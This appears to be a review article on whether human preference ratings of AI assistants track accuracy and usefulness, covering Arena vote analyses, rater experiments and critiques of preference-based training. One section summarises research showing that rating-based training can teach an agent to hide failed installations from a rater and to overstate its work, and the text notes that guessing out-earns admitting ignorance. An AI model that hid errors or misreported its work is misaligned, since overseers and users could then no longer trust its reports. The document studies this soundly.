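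Zhang and colleagues' method needs several people to judge the same comparison, so it suits hired crowdworkers but not Arena, where each prompt gets one vote. Since September 2025, Arena has instead removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. Their method can also mistake honest raters with unusual tastes for cheaters, because such raters rarely agree with others beyond what the AI's choice predicts.

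### Raters who want different things

Unusual tastes matter because an average can hide strong disagreement. Suppose 60% of voters like short answers and choose assistant X over Y 75% of the time, while the other 40% like detailed answers and choose X only 20% of the time. X's overall win rate is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 20% = 53%, so the assistants look nearly equal although each group has a clear favourite. If the groups were the same size, X's win rate would be 47.5% and Y would rank first, even though neither group's preferences had changed.

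A company can discover this only if it knows something about its raters. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was designed to provide that information. It links ratings of 21 models, from about 8,000 conversations, to questionnaires that 1,500 people in 75 countries filled in about their backgrounds and views. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on whose ratings they used. They steered many of the conversations towards values and controversial subjects, where people differ most, so raters probably disagree less about subjects such as spreadsheet formulas. The models in the dataset are also now out of date.

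Researchers have since fitted separate rankings to individual frequent voters on Arena, and these often differ greatly from the public one. Some of that difference must be noise, because one person's votes cover few pairs of models. A more practical step is to divide the votes by subject. In November 2025, Arena added leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. But these categories don't take into account who is asking. If a cardiologist and a worried patient both ask about chest pain, their votes count towards the same medical ranking, though they may need very different answers.

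Once a developer has results for each group, it can weight them to match the people who will use the assistant. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to decide whose preferences count, and the votes don't provide the answer. The votes also don't distinguish differences in taste from factual errors. An even split could mean that half the raters prefer a warm tone and half a dry one, or that half are wrong about whether a dose is safe.

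### More time and AI help for raters

The other corrections apply to votes already cast or to the questions raters are asked. A developer could also help raters judge better by giving them more time or better tools.

Giving raters more time may not improve their judgments much by itself. Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to take up to 20 minutes per judgment, but half of the comparisons took less than two minutes. The researchers suggest that some lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts such as picking the longer document. The same lawyers spent more than twice as long on each checklist as on each comparison, but picked out the better version less often with checklists. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not randomly assign lawyers to work fast or slowly, but it suggests that how raters use their time matters more than how much they have. For example, the students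 who checked Chatbot Arena's votes in 2024 used their time to look up facts.

An AI assistant could recommend an answer to raters, or it could fetch evidence and leave the choice to them. Recommending an answer is risky because raters may defer to it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people relied too much on AI suggestions, even incorrect ones. Current models are far more accurate, but their judgments don't necessarily reflect the raters' priorities. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the same legal tasks and compared its ordering of the three quality levels with the lawyers'. The average rank correlation was 0.375, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini was closer to the lawyers, at 0.611. If raters simply follow such a model, the developer pays people to record the AI's preferences, a problem Zhang and colleagues' detector is meant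 to catch.

Fetching evidence seems more promising, because it lets voters judge things they otherwise couldn't. Voters who can run two programs can see if one fails, and voters who see the relevant passage of a source can tell whether it supports the claim. In Miroyan and colleagues' analysis, citations that supported a claim had a weight of 0.285 in users' votes, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. Correcting for the number of citations would penalise both kinds almost equally, but showing voters which citations are irrelevant might let them make the distinction themselves. However, if everyone uses the same tool and it makes a mistake, they will all make that mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

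### Information that no rater had

Suppose two assistants give different deadlines for appealing against a parking fine, 21 days and 28 days, and none of the raters knows the rule. The raters choose by clarity and tone, so they would vote the same way whichever deadline was correct. Their votes are therefore no evidence about which deadline is correct, however many a developer collects.

Style control can remove the advantage of longer answers, filters can remove raters who weren't reading, and reweighting can make the remaining raters more representative of the public. But if a question asks about a deadline the raters didn't know, someone still has to look up the rule to find out which answer is correct.

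## The view that approval cannot stand in for correctness or benefit

None of the raters in the parking-fine example knew the deadline, so an assistant lost no votes by giving the wrong one. Some researchers think this problem is general. They accept that ratings record what people like, but deny that ratings can show whether an answer is true or helped anyone.

People who hold this view argue against the common assumption that behaviour matching people's preferences also matches their values. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich writes that most widely used AI systems rest on this assumption (IEAI, 2026). *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

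Critics argue that raters can't penalise errors they don't notice, and that even well-informed people can prefer answers that aren't in their interests.

### Errors that raters can't see

Raters vote based on how good an answer seems, so an error they don't notice doesn't lose the answer any votes, however much harm it does later. A developer who only wants votes therefore has no reason to fix it.

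Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this argument mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The standard method of training on preferences applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the true values of two pieces of work, as if the rater could see everything that matters. The paper replaces each true value with the value the rater expects, given the part of the work they can see. A reward model trained on such choices learns the expected value, and the assistant then learns to maximise it. Lang and colleagues prove that when the result differs from what training on true value would have produced, the assistant leads the rater to overestimate its work more, does worse work to avoid being underestimated, or both.

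In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. If the installation fails, the agent can hide the error message, so a log that doesn't mention the software could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose, using invented values, that no attempt is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. The hidden failure is worse because nobody knows to fix it. A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure values the silent log at −3 and prefers it to the one that shows the error. Training on such choices teaches the agent to hide errors, unless raters are more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

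A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Critics of preference ratings expect raters to miss more errors as AI takes on harder work. A museum's opening hours take a minute to check, but checking a long legal analysis can take a specialist days. In *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, OpenAI's McAleese and Trębacz describe an AI critic that points out mistakes to human raters. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but they also warned about the people using such a critic, saying that even an expert with AI help may be unable to judge an answer that is complex enough.

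Raters catch some faults more easily than others. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers judging models that are now obsolete marked down off-topic answers more than 97% of the time but missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Raters can tell that an answer is off-topic by reading the question, but to notice a wrong date they have to know the right one or look it up.

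Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, now warns about its limits. He spoke in Toronto in November 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two called the method a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it gives a model an incentive to score well and doesn't teach it to genuinely help people. Hinton said that getting a system to produce "answers that humans like" does not ensure that it pursues the goals people intended. Christiano (2026) had written that September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, that developers train AI agents "to get as much reward as they can".

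Christiano is mainly concerned with AI takeover, a much larger problem than wrong answers, and told the Toronto audience that he saw "a high risk" of one "within the next three years". His point about reward also applies to any score used in training, including scores from automatic tests. But one need not share his forecast to accept the narrower point that training on a score raises the score, and improves what people care about only to the extent that the two are correlated.

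### How the less accurate assistant can win

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Assistant A gives a wrong answer to 10% of questions and assistant B to 20%, independently. Raters spot 30% of the errors. If they spot an error in only one answer, they choose the other answer. Otherwise they judge by style and choose B 60% of the time. There are no ties.

| What the rater spots | If raters spot 30% of errors | If raters spot every error | How often B wins |
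|---|---|---|---|
| An error in A's answer only | 2.8% of comparisons | 8.0% | always |
| An error in B's answer only | 5.8% | 18.0% | never |
| No error, or one in each answer | 91.4% | 74.0% | 60% |
| **B's overall win rate** | **57.6%** | **52.4%** | |

The 2.8% in the first row is the 3% chance that A makes an error and the rater spots it (0.10 × 0.30), multiplied by the 94% chance that the rater spots no error in B's answer. B's win rate is 2.8% plus 60% of 91.4%.

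Assistant B is wrong twice as often as assistant A and still wins about 58% of the comparisons. If raters spotted every error, B's win rate would fall by only about five percentage points, so B would still win most comparisons. Better checking would catch the errors raters miss, but the win rate would still be an average over all questions. Because errors are rare and style can affect the vote on every question, many small advantages in style outweigh a few serious failures.

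Averaging ratings across questions hides differences in accuracy more as models improve and errors become rarer. Suppose A erred on 1% of questions and B on 2%, and raters preferred B 60% of the time when both answers were correct. B would win about 59% of comparisons even if raters spotted every error. The win rate would be almost no guide to accuracy, although a single error could be dangerous.

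A vote also doesn't measure how much an answer helps or harms the user. Suppose B's clearer style saves its users a minute on every question, and a wrong answer wastes an hour. Over 1,000 questions, B saves 1,000 minutes, but its 100 extra errors waste 6,000. If each error wasted only five minutes, B would be the more useful assistant. The votes would be the same in both cases. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer would help only if they knew how serious an error would be.

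If style control removed B's whole advantage in style in this example, raters who spotted 30% of errors would prefer A, the more accurate assistant, 51.5% of the time, and raters who spotted every error would prefer it 55% of the time. A would rank first in both cases, but at 30% detection its lead would take thousands of votes to confirm. If raters spotted no errors, the votes would split evenly, however many there were.

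### Preferences and interests

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings as "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A rater who says which answer follows the instructions better is judging it as an answer to those instructions. On this view, even if raters could see every error, their choices would not measure what is good for them or which answer will improve the user's life.

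Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the preference someone states when asked from what would be best for that person, and from what the person would think is right if they considered everyone affected. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. This doesn't establish whether a developer should offer such a model, since the users weren't asked about the law or the copyright holders.

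A person's preference at the moment of reading can also conflict with their interests. For example, someone furious with their manager may ask for a resignation letter and prefer the most cutting version. The letter contains no factual errors and does what they asked, but a week later they may wish the assistant had suggested waiting until morning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same concern that assistants with information only about users' choices may serve short-term goals at the expense of long-term well-being.

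Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it a partial solution to ask what people would prefer if they knew more or had thought longer. This works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people also adapt to what is available to them, or to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. Someone used to flattery from an assistant may sincerely prefer flattering answers, even knowing that they are flattery. An assistant trained to satisfy people's current preferences could also change those preferences.

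Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences as "simply information as to what we truly care about", and would instead judge a general-purpose assistant by the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and takes account of other people. People would still have to judge whether an answer meets those standards, so the proposal keeps human ratings but asks raters a different question.

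Holders of this view also accept training on preferences for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people can weigh cost against quality for themselves. By that reasoning, votes on answers about travel plans are less of a concern than those on answers about whether to leave a job.

It is hard to decide what someone's interests are if their own choice doesn't settle it. A developer that overrides users for their own good may be imposing its own tastes. Measuring usefulness avoids some of this, but someone still has to choose which results count.

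### Replies to the critics

People who rely on preference ratings can reply that users can often check the answers they rate. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see if the total is right. Lang and colleagues' mathematics supports this reply, because the gap between apparent and true value disappears when the rater sees everything relevant. The reply is much weaker for medical or legal advice, where the consequences may appear months after the vote.

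A second reply is that reputations correct mistakes over time. If an assistant keeps giving wrong deadlines, people will find out and stop trusting it. Lang and colleagues offer some mathematical support by showing that an ideally rational rater who knew exactly how a model behaves could judge it correctly without seeing its work. But they call this case unrealistic, and one person's experience provides far less knowledge of a model than that. Suppose someone asks each assistant in the illustration 50 questions and later discovers half of the errors. On average they will find two or three from A and five from B, but about one person in five will find at least as many from A as from B.

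Thousands of users together could easily tell the two assistants apart, but Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. This prevents favouritism towards famous companies, but it also stops voters from using what they have learned about an assistant's reliability. That knowledge is more likely to show in which assistants people keep using, which is separate evidence from a pairwise rating.

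Expert judgment, the critics' usual alternative, is also fallible. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment seemed to favour longer documents, much as volunteers do, which is a good reason not to treat an expert's overall preference as the truth. This fallibility is less of a problem for factual correctness, because an expert who states a deadline can cite the rule that sets it, and others can check it. Without such a source, the expert's view is one more opinion, and the person who asked may be a better judge of what they need.

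The most important reply, in principle, is that votes could correlate with accuracy even if raters never saw the hidden errors. A carefully trained model may make fewer errors of every kind, so the model with fewer visible faults may also have fewer hidden ones. For example, raters preferred OpenAI's early InstructGPT to GPT-3, and it was also more truthful. The illustration excluded this possibility by making the less accurate assistant the more stylish one.

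Better checking may also delay the problem. According to an interview summary, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders (the people or programs that score a model's work in training) to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Where the three views disagree

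Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a pleasant style is worth. The rest depends on these questions of fact:

- How often do raters notice a factual error, and do they vote against the answer when they do? Those who trust users' choices expect this to happen often enough for the votes to reflect accuracy. The critics expect raters to miss most errors that take specialist knowledge to find.
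- Can more time, better tools or access to sources make raters reliable on answers they couldn't have written themselves? People who correct the ratings are the most hopeful about this.
- After adjusting for style, do the models that win more votes make fewer errors? They could do so even if raters miss most individual errors.
- Do people who receive the higher-rated answers make better decisions, learn more or get more done?
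- How much harm do the rare errors cause, compared with the small benefits of an answer that people like better?
- If ratings and correctness do go together, does that last once developers train models to win the ratings and choose which versions to release by them?

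## Do raters notice and penalise factual errors?

Arena's voters favour the more accurate answer, but mainly when the other one is badly wrong. The most detailed evidence is a November 2026 analysis by Fradkin and colleagues of votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They had an AI model, GLM 5.2, score both answers in every comparison for accuracy, from 0 to 10. When the scores differed, the higher-scoring answer won 58% of the time, with a tie counted as half a win. When the two answers fell into different bands (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10), the one in the higher band won 64% of the time.

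### How much accuracy counts in ordinary votes

Those win rates mix accuracy with everything else that voters like, since a more accurate answer may also be longer or come from a model that writes better. To separate these influences, Fradkin and colleagues fitted an extended Bradley–Terry formula to 115,396 comparisons. It gives each answer a value V:

V = style + model − w × L(s)

logit P(A beats B) = V_A − V_B

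The style term covers thirteen features, such as length, tables and tone, weighted as in style control. The model term covers whatever else voters like about the model that wrote the answer. L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of s, and it is zero for a score of 10. The weight w is how much the voter cares about accuracy, and its average is 1. The penalty can have any shape as long as it grows when the score falls. This assumes that an error never makes an answer better.

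The fitted penalties imply these win rates for a perfect answer over a flawed one in the same style from the same model, assuming a voter with average tastes and an average prompt. The rates exclude votes that reject both answers and count a tie as half a win.

| Accuracy score of the other answer | How often the perfect answer wins |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 8 | 56% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 5 | 62% |
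| 4 | 68% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 99% |

Accuracy has a larger effect than anything else in the formula, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. An answer that scores 10 for accuracy beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time, while a 7 beats a 3 73% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than an equally accurate rival wins 60% of the time. Fradkin and colleagues measure length on a logarithmic scale, and the spread they report implies that the longer answer is a little over three times the length of its rival. Tripling an answer's length would therefore roughly make up for a fall in accuracy from 10 to 6.

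A few serious errors barely affect a win rate under these weights, as in the invented example of assistants A and B. Suppose two models give equally good answers, except that one drops to a 3 on one question in twenty. The more reliable model would win 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 79%, or about 51% of comparisons. If the less reliable model also wrote answers about 80% longer, it would win about 53% and rank first.

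Voters differ in how much they care about accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of voters give it no weight, while a voter at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% depends on their assumption that nobody prefers errors. Without that assumption, the formula fitted the votes equally well with 10% of voters mildly preferring less accurate answers. A version with three groups of voters fitted better than either: 35% gave accuracy almost no weight, 48% gave it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% gave it 5.3 times the average. That last group accounted for about 90% of the total weight on accuracy.

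The same person may appear in more than one of these groups. The analysis treats every vote separately, so it can't distinguish a person who never cares about accuracy from one who cares when asking about a contract but not when asking for a limerick.

### What the AI judge's mistakes do to the figures

GLM 5.2 had only the prompt and the answer to work from, and it sometimes scored answers wrongly. To check its scores, Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score both answers in 1,400 of the comparisons. The two models put 81% of answers in the same band. Their high scores mostly matched, but of the answers GLM put in the middle band, Opus put only 46% there, with 37% higher and 17% lower.

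Random mistakes by the judge make voters look more indifferent to errors than they are. For example, voters might choose a flawless answer over one with a small error 62% of the time, but the judge might have flagged an error that wasn't there in 40% of the comparisons. Voters would split evenly on those, so the measured win rate would be 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 57%. Similarly, some of the 16% who seem to ignore accuracy may instead have disagreed with the judge.

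If a plausible false claim fools both the judge and the voters, the answer gets a high accuracy score and may also win the vote, which then counts as a vote for accuracy. The figures therefore measure only how voters treat errors that the judge, a fairly cheap AI model, can find by reading.

Many of the lowest-scoring answers also had faults that a voter could easily see. One answer with a score of 0 claimed to have watched a YouTube video and gave the moment when a player came up to bat, which the user could check by opening the link they had supplied. Another, with a score of 5, said that China's college entrance exam is usually on the last weekend of June, then gave 7 and 8 June as the dates for two years. The judge also gave very low scores to answers that didn't address a factual question. Voters who penalise such answers may still miss a wrong date in an otherwise sensible paragraph.

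*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that Chatbot Arena voters penalised severe errors but barely penalised moderate or minor ones. The study used about 5,200 votes that picked a winner, all from the Arena's early data. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on 29 properties, including the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. The study estimated that, all else equal, an answer with fewer severe errors than its rival would win 62.9% of the time. The estimate was 52.5% for an answer with fewer moderate errors and 49.0% for one with fewer minor errors.

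Li and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo choose between the same answers. Its win rate for answers with fewer severe errors was 76.2%, and they concluded that people are less sensitive to errors than the best models. But GPT-4-Turbo had also decided which answers contained errors, so its choices were bound to match those decisions more closely than human voters' choices did. Four of the researchers checked its error annotations and agreed with 85%. Their statistical method also starts by assuming that most properties matter little, which pulls the win rates for weak effects towards 50%.

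How much voters cared about severe errors also depended on the type of question. On questions that call for knowledge, they valued the absence of severe errors more than any other property, including length. On requests for advice, the three properties they valued most were rich information, length and good formatting.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Voters don't seem to check citations much, even though a citation makes a claim easy to check. Miroyan and colleagues found that irrelevant citations attracted almost as many votes as supporting ones. They used AI models to split the answers in about 800 conversations into separate claims, read the page cited for each, and record whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

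Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes, though a small penalty could have gone undetected in a sample of this size. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false, since a true statement may be linked to the wrong page. But anyone who opened a contradicting page could have seen the conflict, so the most likely explanation is that few voters opened the links.

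Voters do seem to respond to better information in other ways. Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model in Arena's ordinary text section with and without web search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall (143 votes with search, 156 without and 245 ties). Voters preferred the version with search on factual lookups (p = 0.012), although this was one of several categories the researchers tested. The answers written with search tended to include precise figures, dates and names. Voters may have recognised that these were right or just liked the detail, which a model can also make up.

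### Errors that raters don't see

A rater who votes for the less accurate answer may have missed the error, noticed it and not cared, or rightly judged it minor. Researchers can't tell which from the vote alone, so they have to ask raters about errors directly or tell them where the errors are. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For example, a tool that points out errors helps only raters who would have minded them.

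*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested only whether people notice errors. The researchers showed 301 people questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now replaced by better models. They included many questions that were hard for the models, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

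Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

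In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and some answers had no explanation. Participants trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling which answers were right. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none. Longer answers may therefore win some of their votes on Arena because people trust them more, even when they are no more likely to be correct.

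Participants also trusted answers that began "I am sure" more than those that began "I am not sure". This is sensible if the wording matches the model's real chance of being right. In an analysis of only the cases where it matched, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Confident wording that has nothing to do with accuracy makes errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues tested this with 1,500 answers that models had written under hidden instructions, some of which told them to sound cautious and others to sound authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. This was the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

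| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary answers, more than half of it in cautious ones and less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so each of their rates is based on roughly 6 to 14 errors. They also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased.

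The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, which works out to less than three minutes per pair at the hourly rate the paper reports, and they were also checking for six other kinds of error in that time.

An assertive tone alone doesn't seem to win many votes. In Fradkin and colleagues' formula, an assertive answer wins about 49% of the time against an equally accurate one that is neither assertive nor tentative, and a tentative answer wins about 47.5% of the time. Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but the cautious answers in their study were often less useful. For example, one answer to a question about making sloe gin contained a disclaimer about not knowing much about it, followed by instructions for ordinary gin. The main danger of an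 assertive tone may therefore be that it hides errors. Fradkin and colleagues' formula can't be used to test this, because it applies the same penalty for an error whatever the tone.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with retrieved evidence, AI explanations or both. The time they took was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.10). Unaided participants knew they were mostly guessing and reported low confidence. Those with help were generally confident even when they were wrong, averaging more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those given only an AI explanation were less confident than those with retrieved evidence.

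Programmers can test an answer by running the code, and they do better than the crowdworkers did, but they still miss many errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They then had 12 programmers compare a total of 56 pairs of answers, each with one from ChatGPT and one written by a person on the forum. Every participant tested code from at least one answer, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms online, but they still missed 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven participants said that ChatGPT's thorough and readable explanations had convinced them.

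The same programmers did penalise the errors they noticed. They chose the human answer 65% of the time and on average rated it as more correct, and ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. The paper emphasises that they still preferred ChatGPT 35% of the time and that 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. The significance of the 77% depends on how many of all the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong. If that share was also about 77%, their choices among those answers were unrelated to correctness, and if it was closer to 52%, they tended to prefer the wrong ones. With so few participants, any of these percentages could be off by more than ten points. The study used the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which makes far more programming errors than current models.

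### Errors that raters see and accept

In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria told raters what was false, so the raters did not have to notice errors themselves. They ran four experiments with a total of 300 crowdworkers, each of whom chose one answer from each of five pairs of ChatGPT answers.

In two of the experiments, both answers had the same text, including false statements. One version crossed out false statements in grey and put true ones in underlined bold. The other left everything unmarked, and participants preferred it 60% of the time. This fell to 51% when participants had to say after each choice whether a particular sentence was true and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. These results are weak evidence that people accept falsehoods, because nobody chose between a true answer and a false one. Participants said the unmarked version looked neater and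 the marked one was handier for checking facts.

The other two experiments, which are more relevant to preference ratings, had participants choose between two answers to a question about a recent event that ChatGPT couldn't know about. One answer admitted this and the other gave false information, as the instructions explained. Participants preferred the false answer 70% of the time, and 68% when they also had to judge a sentence from the answer they chose. Of those who chose the false answer and then judged a sentence, 85% judged it correctly, so most hadn't been fooled.

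The crowdworkers hadn't asked the question and had no use for the answer, so a false one didn't harm them. They were paid 50 cents for about three minutes' work, and in their feedback they rated accuracy as more important than confidence. Some may have judged which answer looked more like a reply to the question. The result therefore doesn't show that 70% of people prefer to be lied to.

Users who asked the question themselves also dislike answers that admit a limit. In Li and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena, admitting limits was among the three least valued properties in each of nine groups of prompts, from creative writing to knowledge questions. Hosking and colleagues found something similar when they had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers and another group score the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than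 any other error, while factual errors lowered it much less.

These results suggest that an assistant that doesn't know the answer will usually win more votes by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. Users are sometimes right to prefer a guess. Someone who wants the name of an actor in an old film loses little if the guess is wrong, and may recognise the right name when they see it. But the same preference is harmful when someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together.

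The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study who weren't asked to look for errors may have penalised factual errors only lightly because they missed some that the other group marked, rather than because they noticed and accepted them. The group that was asked to look for errors also gave overall scores, and these were more closely related to nearly every kind of error. Being asked to check therefore seems to change how people rate, either because they notice more or because the question reminds them that errors matter.

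Li and colleagues also found that voters who had expressed an opinion in the prompt valued support for that opinion more than any other property. When a prompt contained a mistake or bias, correcting it wasn't among the three properties voters valued most. Some of these voters may have resented the correction. Others probably still believed what they had written, so an answer that repeated the mistake would have looked right to them.

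### Errors that are minor

A rater who notices a small error can reasonably vote for the answer anyway. For example, a plan for a weekend in Lille is still good if it gets the age of a church wrong. Fradkin and colleagues instructed their AI judge that a score of 6 or 7 allows for one minor error or unsupported claim. The 57% win rate of flawless answers over answers with those scores is therefore not clear evidence of bad judgment.

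Voters also seem to penalise errors less on prompts where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. For prompts one standard deviation further in that direction, the penalty for an error falls to 58% of its usual size, and an answer with a perfect score beats one scored 7 only 54% of the time. Errors may matter less on such prompts, or they may be harder to find in a long answer full of lists and tables.

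People can judge whether an error is minor only if they understand what it affects. Kabir and colleagues observed that programmers often underestimated how wrong an answer was when they couldn't easily test it. An AI judge can make the same mistake. For example, it might give a 7 to an answer about income tax that gets only one threshold wrong, even if that threshold determines whether the user has to file a return, which is what they needed to know.

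### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies of votes find that accuracy matters more than anything else, while Steyvers and colleagues find that people can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Both findings can be true because they involve different errors. Some of the worst answers on Arena contain made-up observations or don't address the question. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, every wrong answer was a plausible reply to the question, usually with a fluent explanation.

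In ordinary votes, larger errors tend to be easier to see, because an answer that is wrong throughout gives the reader more chances to notice. The steep penalty for bad answers therefore doesn't show that voters punish every serious error. A wrong drug dose in an otherwise excellent answer is a serious error, but it looks just like a correct dose. Results from Steyvers and colleagues and from Hosking and colleagues suggest that most non-experts would miss it.

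Subject knowledge helps raters, but they may not always use it. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts gave 260 ratings, with written reasons, on 140 pairs of long answers. They gave more weight to completeness and factual accuracy than to surface features such as conciseness and level of detail, which crowdworkers tended to focus on. But Hosking and colleagues point out that people's stated reasons are unlikely to reveal all their biases. The lawyers who compared legal documents for Yang and colleagues, for example, seemed to favour longer ones. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between programmers' expertise in a topic and overlooking errors, although a study of 12 people would detect only a very strong link.

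Being able to check an answer may matter at least as much as expertise. The programmers caught about 61% of the wrong answers, whereas crowdworkers reported factual errors in ordinary answers at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. The two groups differed in knowledge, pay and the kind of errors they faced, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of running code. But the idea is consistent with Kabir and colleagues' study, in which participants did worst on answers they would have had to test in a full programming environment or check against long documentation.

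The studies suggest that votes are most trustworthy on short factual questions and on code the user can run, where errors are obvious or quick to check, and least trustworthy when non-experts judge long, confident answers about specialist subjects.

### Whether this holds for current models

The votes and experiments on factual errors all involved models from 2025 or earlier, and most of the experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. The legal documents in Yang and colleagues' study came from a newer model, but the versions differed in overall quality, so the results don't show how often lawyers catch false statements.

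Errors have become rarer as models have improved. In the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, about 69% of answers had an accuracy score of 7 or more. When they collected answers to Arena prompts from ten of the stronger models of that period, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, 82% did. Current models are better, so more comparisons will pair two answers near the top of the scale, where a three-point difference in accuracy changes the win rate by only seven percentage points.

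The errors that remain in current models' answers are probably also harder to see, because developers can find and fix the obvious ones first, and training on ratings may make errors harder to detect. To measure this, researchers could plant errors of known seriousness in these answers and have people vote before and after learning where the errors are. Votes that changed would show how many errors people had missed. Where votes stayed the same, a specialist could judge whether the errors were really harmless.

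## Do higher-rated answers leave people better off?

People usually vote before they have used an answer, so researchers have to measure what happens to voters afterward to find out whether higher-rated answers are also more useful.

### What a proper test needs

To test whether ratings of tax advice track its usefulness, researchers could randomly assign people to assistant X or Y, ask them to rate the advice immediately, and later check their tax returns. If X got higher ratings and its users also filed more accurate returns, the higher-rated assistant would also be the more useful one.

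Random assignment matters because people who choose a particular assistant for themselves may already be better at tax. The ratings and the results must also concern the same answers, since an assistant that gives good tax advice may give poor medical advice. People must rate the answers before they learn the results, because an unexpected refund would raise their rating of any adviser. The test also needs two assistants, because comparing people who have AI with people who don't can show that AI helps, but not that the better-liked of two assistants helps more.

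No study described here does all of this with pairwise votes. In most, each person used one assistant and scored it. A rough equivalent of a win rate for such scores is the chance that a random user of assistant X gives a higher score than a random user of assistant Y, with ties counted as half.

### Ratings before and after the result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to this design. They had 200 people shop for products with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. Participants could ask the chatbot about the required feature and the price before buying one product or none. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

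Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings made straight after a conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings made after a simulated outcome. Another AI model supplied the ratings for both. Both chatbots were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now obsolete.

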